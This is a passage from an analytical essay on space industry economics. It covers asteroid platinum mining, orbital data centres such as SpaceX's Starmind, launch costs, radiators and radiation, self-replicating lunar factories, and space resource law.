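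Platinum is more promising. Suppose it sells for $50,000 a kilogram and makes up 30 parts per million of a metallic asteroid, about the concentration in the richer iron meteorites. Each kilogram of platinum then requires processing 33 tonnes of metal. With the costs in the first row, the equipment would have to process 29 times its own weight every day for five years to break even. With the costs in the last row, it would have to process 0.7 times its own weight a day, which is plausible for ordinary machinery. *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (Hein, Matheson and Fries, 2018) likewise finds that the processing rate largely determines whether such a mission is profitable, and recommends sending many small spacecraft.

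Successful space mining would lower the price of platinum. The world's supply is a little over 200 tonnes a year, including recycled metal. Suppose it is 200 tonnes, other producers keep their output the same, and a 1 per cent increase in supply lowers the price by about 2 per cent.

| Platinum imported per year | New price per kg | Importer's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | $41,300 | $0.8 billion |
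| 200 tonnes | $12,500 | $2.5 billion |
| 1,000 tonnes | $1,400 | $1.4 billion |

On these assumptions, no importer could earn more than $2.5 billion a year, however much platinum the asteroid held. Some existing mines would close, which would limit the fall in price, and people might find new uses for cheap platinum. Estimates that value a single asteroid in the trillions of dollars are still meaningless, because they multiply its whole metal content by today's price. Platinum users would gain much more from large imports than the mining company would.

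No company has come close to testing any of this. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, two early companies, had given up asteroid mining by 2019. A third, AstroForge, lost contact with its Odin probe soon after launch in February 2025. Some companies have hoped to sell water in orbit as rocket propellant, which would avoid having to bring it down to Earth. But customers would pay no more for that water than it costs to launch their own, so cheaper rockets would reduce the miner's income as well as its costs.

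### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million computing satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). An earlier FCC notice (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's full power. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that each satellite would supply its computers with 175 kilowatts on average. The whole constellation, called Starmind, would use about three times as much power as all the world's data centres did in 2025, but less than 1 per cent of the world's energy use.

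The licence covers only radio links, and the FCC has yet to settle how SpaceX must dispose of satellites above 600 kilometres, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must have one working satellite by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) puts the first launch in the third quarter of 2027, while The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites* reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised the fourth quarter.

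Google's Project Suncatcher launched a prototype satellite with four AI chips into orbit on 1 October 2026, and one of the chips has since answered prompts from the ground. The satellite can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Google plans to launch two laser-linked satellites in 2027. Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 computing satellites, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

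Space is attractive because solar panels can collect more energy there. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a panel is almost always in the sun and collects up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), which estimates the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, uses a more cautious figure of three to five times as much as at a good site on Earth.

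| Location and power supply | Cost per GW over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg, mass cut by 17% | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg, mass cut by 54% | $30.3 billion |

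Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion in every row, so even the most favourable orbital case is only 18 per cent cheaper than the cheapest case on the ground.

The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground ones today, and doubts that they will become competitive. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates how much a company could spend on a satellite and still match costs on the ground. The power and cooling equipment and the rest of the spacecraft weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Comparable infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the company could therefore spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. A dedicated launch on SpaceX's present Falcon 9 rocket alone costs 3.4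 to 13.5 times as much.

The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Forethought's slower scenario puts about 4 GW in orbit with 1,095 launches, which also works out at around 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Musk has claimed 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The analyses differ on the cost of building satellites. If launch fell to $100 per kilogram, Turyshev's allowance would leave $150 to $900 per kilogram for construction. A family car costs about $20 per kilogram and an airliner more than $1,000, so satellites would have to be mass-produced. Full automation could make that possible, but it would also make solar farms on the ground cheaper.

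### The price of a launch

Every optimistic estimate depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought estimates that a launch would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw the whole rocket away, $228 if the lower stage flew ten times, $93 if both stages flew ten times, and $51 if both flew 25 times. Fuel and ground operations would keep the cost above about $13. These figures are SpaceX's own costs, and it could charge customers much more because it has no close competitor.

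SpaceX caught Starship's upper stage for the first time in November 2026 but lost the booster on the same flight, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. The catch alone doesn't show that Starship can fly repeatedly with little repair between flights, as the estimates assume.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use a different method to project a launch price of $200 per kilogram. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If that trend continues from $1,800 per kilogram at 400 tonnes launched, the price will reach $200 after nearly ten more doublings, at about 370,000 tonnes, or 1,800 Starship flights. They expect this by about 2035 if SpaceX flies 180 times a year. At $200, launching solar power would cost about $810 per kilowatt a year, compared with the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres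 pay for electricity. The paper acknowledges that the orbital figure leaves out the cost of building the satellites, so the comparison understates the cost of power in space.

Starmind would need far more flights. Starship can carry at most 60 of SpaceX's next internet satellites, according to Mediasat. If the computing satellites were no heavier, launching a million of them would take nearly 17,000 flights. Satellites last about five years, so replacing them would take more than 3,300 flights a year. American authorities currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough to carry about half a gigawatt of computing, according to Forethought. At that rate the fleet could never exceed about 2.5 gigawatts, because by then old satellites would fail as fast as new ones arrived.

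### Cooling, radiation and repair

Cooling in space requires large radiators, but their weight matters more than their size. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding a gigawatt of heat would take 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to 5,700 tonnes. At $100 per kilogram, the lighter radiators would cost $0.6 billion to launch instead of $7.7 billion. Engineers have tested similar panels on the ground, but nobody has flown them on this scale.

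Radiation is a smaller problem for answering users' requests than for training new models. When Google exposed its chips to a proton beam, the memory began to malfunction at almost three times the dose the chips would receive in five years in space, but there were no permanent failures even at 20 times that five-year dose. Each chip would make about nine silent errors a year. For a chip answering one request a second, that is one error in more than 3 million answers. But if 100,000 chips trained a model together, one of them would make a silent error about every 36 seconds. The training software would have to catch these errors before they spread.

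Training also requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares 8,000 satellites with 8,000 racks of chips on the ground. If each satellite has laser links only to its neighbours, about 400 links connect the two halves of a cube-shaped cluster, and about 89 connect the two halves of a flat one. The cables in a ground data centre provide at least 4,000 paths between its two halves. Van Berkel concludes that satellites might compete with ground data centres at running models, but probably not at training the largest ones.

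Broken chips are hard to replace in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of computing capacity fails each year, leaving 62 per cent after five years, and therefore adds 38 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips. This looks pessimistic, because capacity would average about 80 per cent over the five years, and launching 25 per cent more at the start would make up for the loss. Sending people to make repairs would be worth the cost only for a station of at least 0.3 to 1 GW in low orbit, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Capable robots would make repair much cheaper, but they would have to travel between satellites.

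Critics also warn of harm to others. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed SpaceX's application, and objectors raised the risk of collisions and of debris hitting people. Satellites that burn up on re-entry leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. Van Berkel cites an American government simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures there by 1.5 °C and affected the ozone layer. If Starmind's satellites weighed two tonnes each and were replaced every five years, 400,000 tonnes would burn up each year.

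### From gigawatts to petawatts

Zhu and Zhu propose that an orbital data centre should keep more heat off the Earth than its launch adds. A data centre launched on Starship would meet this criterion. Each flight burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, including roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, and releases about 330 MJ per kilogram of cargo. A satellite with a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt of power would take about five months to use as much energy as its launch released.

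Supplying the fuel would be harder. Moving 1 petawatt of computing into orbit, enough to matter for the Earth's heat limit, would take 40 billion tonnes of satellites. Launching them on Starship would burn about 270 billion tonnes of methane, roughly half of the world's remaining recoverable natural gas. Factories could make methane from carbon dioxide and water, though this would take more energy, and lighter satellites would need less fuel. But launching from Earth is a poor way to build an industry of that size. Factories on the Moon or on asteroids could use local material and lift it against much weaker gravity.

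### Factories that make their own parts

A space factory's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. The higher the closure, the less mass has to be launched from Earth. A factory with 90 per cent closure by mass needs 100 kilograms from Earth for every tonne of new equipment.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 summer study, describes a 100-tonne lunar factory that could build a copy of itself in a year. It would dig up soil, extract metals and glass, and make most of its own parts, with an expected closure (self-sufficiency) of 90 to 96 per cent. The rest, called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and precision bearings.

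After ten doublings there would be 1,024 such factories, and the copies would have needed 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of imported parts. Imports would also have to double every year. With 96 per cent closure, a given launched mass supports 25 times as much factory mass as launching everything would, a gain of less than five doublings. If the factories imported only chips, at a ten-thousandth of their mass, the gain would be more than 13 doublings. The last few per cent of closure therefore matter more to long-term growth than the first 90.

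*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger and colleagues, 2013) proposes starting with a less capable factory and improving it in stages. The first machines on the Moon make gases, crude metals and solar cells, while complete machines still come from Earth. Later generations import only boxes of electronics, then only chips, and finally make the chips themselves. In the model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes instead allows faster manufacturing and produces as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment with 100,000 robots.

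That result depends heavily on the final stage. A lunar industry could control its machines with much simpler chips than AI needs, but making those chips would still take pure chemicals and precise tools, and the Moon has little carbon. A few tens of tonnes of equipment would have to do most of what an industrial economy does, on a small scale. The model shows what growth would follow if engineers could design such equipment, but not whether they can.

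Experiments since 1980 have tested only single steps. NASA's MOXIE instrument made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth. A European printer on the International Space Station made metal parts in 2024 using wire from Earth. None of these machines could make any significant part of itself.

Better AI would help most with operating and repairing equipment. A signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so people on Earth can control slow machines there. The round trip to the asteroid belt usually takes more than 20 minutes, so a machine there would have to deal with a jammed drill by itself. AI could also redesign equipment to use fewer kinds of parts, which would raise closure. Engineers would still have to learn how dust, vacuum and extreme temperatures wear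 out machinery, and some of that testing would take years no matter how capable the AI was.

### When moving out would pay

An industry would move to space when the extra cost of operating there fell below what it paid for land and the right to release heat on Earth. By Forethought's figures for computing, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, orbit costs $11.4 billion more per gigawatt over five years than the cheapest ground option. A charge on Earth of roughly 26 cents per kilowatt-hour for heat or land would close that gap. At $100 per kilogram, no charge would be needed.

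Land alone is unlikely to become that expensive soon. A solar farm that averages 50 watts per square metre needs 20 square metres for each kilowatt. To make up the 26 cents, land rent would have to reach about $114 per square metre a year, nearly 3,000 times what American farmers pay to rent cropland. Releasing heat could become expensive sooner, because warming harms everyone and governments might ration heat emissions. Computing would then move to space first. Heavy industry would follow only if its customers were also in space, because sending its products back to Earth would bring heat too.

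An economy that waited until waste heat limited growth on Earth before building in space would have to slow down on Earth while its space industry grew. If energy use on Earth doubled every year and came from fission or fusion, it would reach 1 petawatt in less than six years. A 100-tonne lunar factory that doubled every year would take about 29 years to grow to the 40 billion tonnes needed to supply the same power in orbit. Landing a million tonnes first would shorten this to about 15 years.

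### Who may own what they dig up

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all countries explore and use space but forbids them to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. It makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but does not specify whether miners own the ore they extract. A 2015 US law gives American citizens ownership of the resources they extract, though not of the ground those resources came from, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. About 60 countries, not including China or Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles which also hold that extraction is not in itself a territorial claim.

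The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats lunar resources as the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international body to manage their use, but none of the countries that launch people into space has ratified it. A United Nations working group is due to propose principles for space resources in 2027. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, suggests that existing space treaties may also need updating for data centres. For example, one country's regulator has approved a Starmind fleet with about 60 times as many satellites as are now operating, in orbits that every country uses.

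None of the national laws limits how much of a celestial body one company may take. Mining a few thousand tonnes of ice from a lunar crater would be fairly easy to reconcile with the treaty's ban on territorial claims. Taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors would be much harder to reconcile with the treaty, because it would leave no planet for other countries to explore or use.
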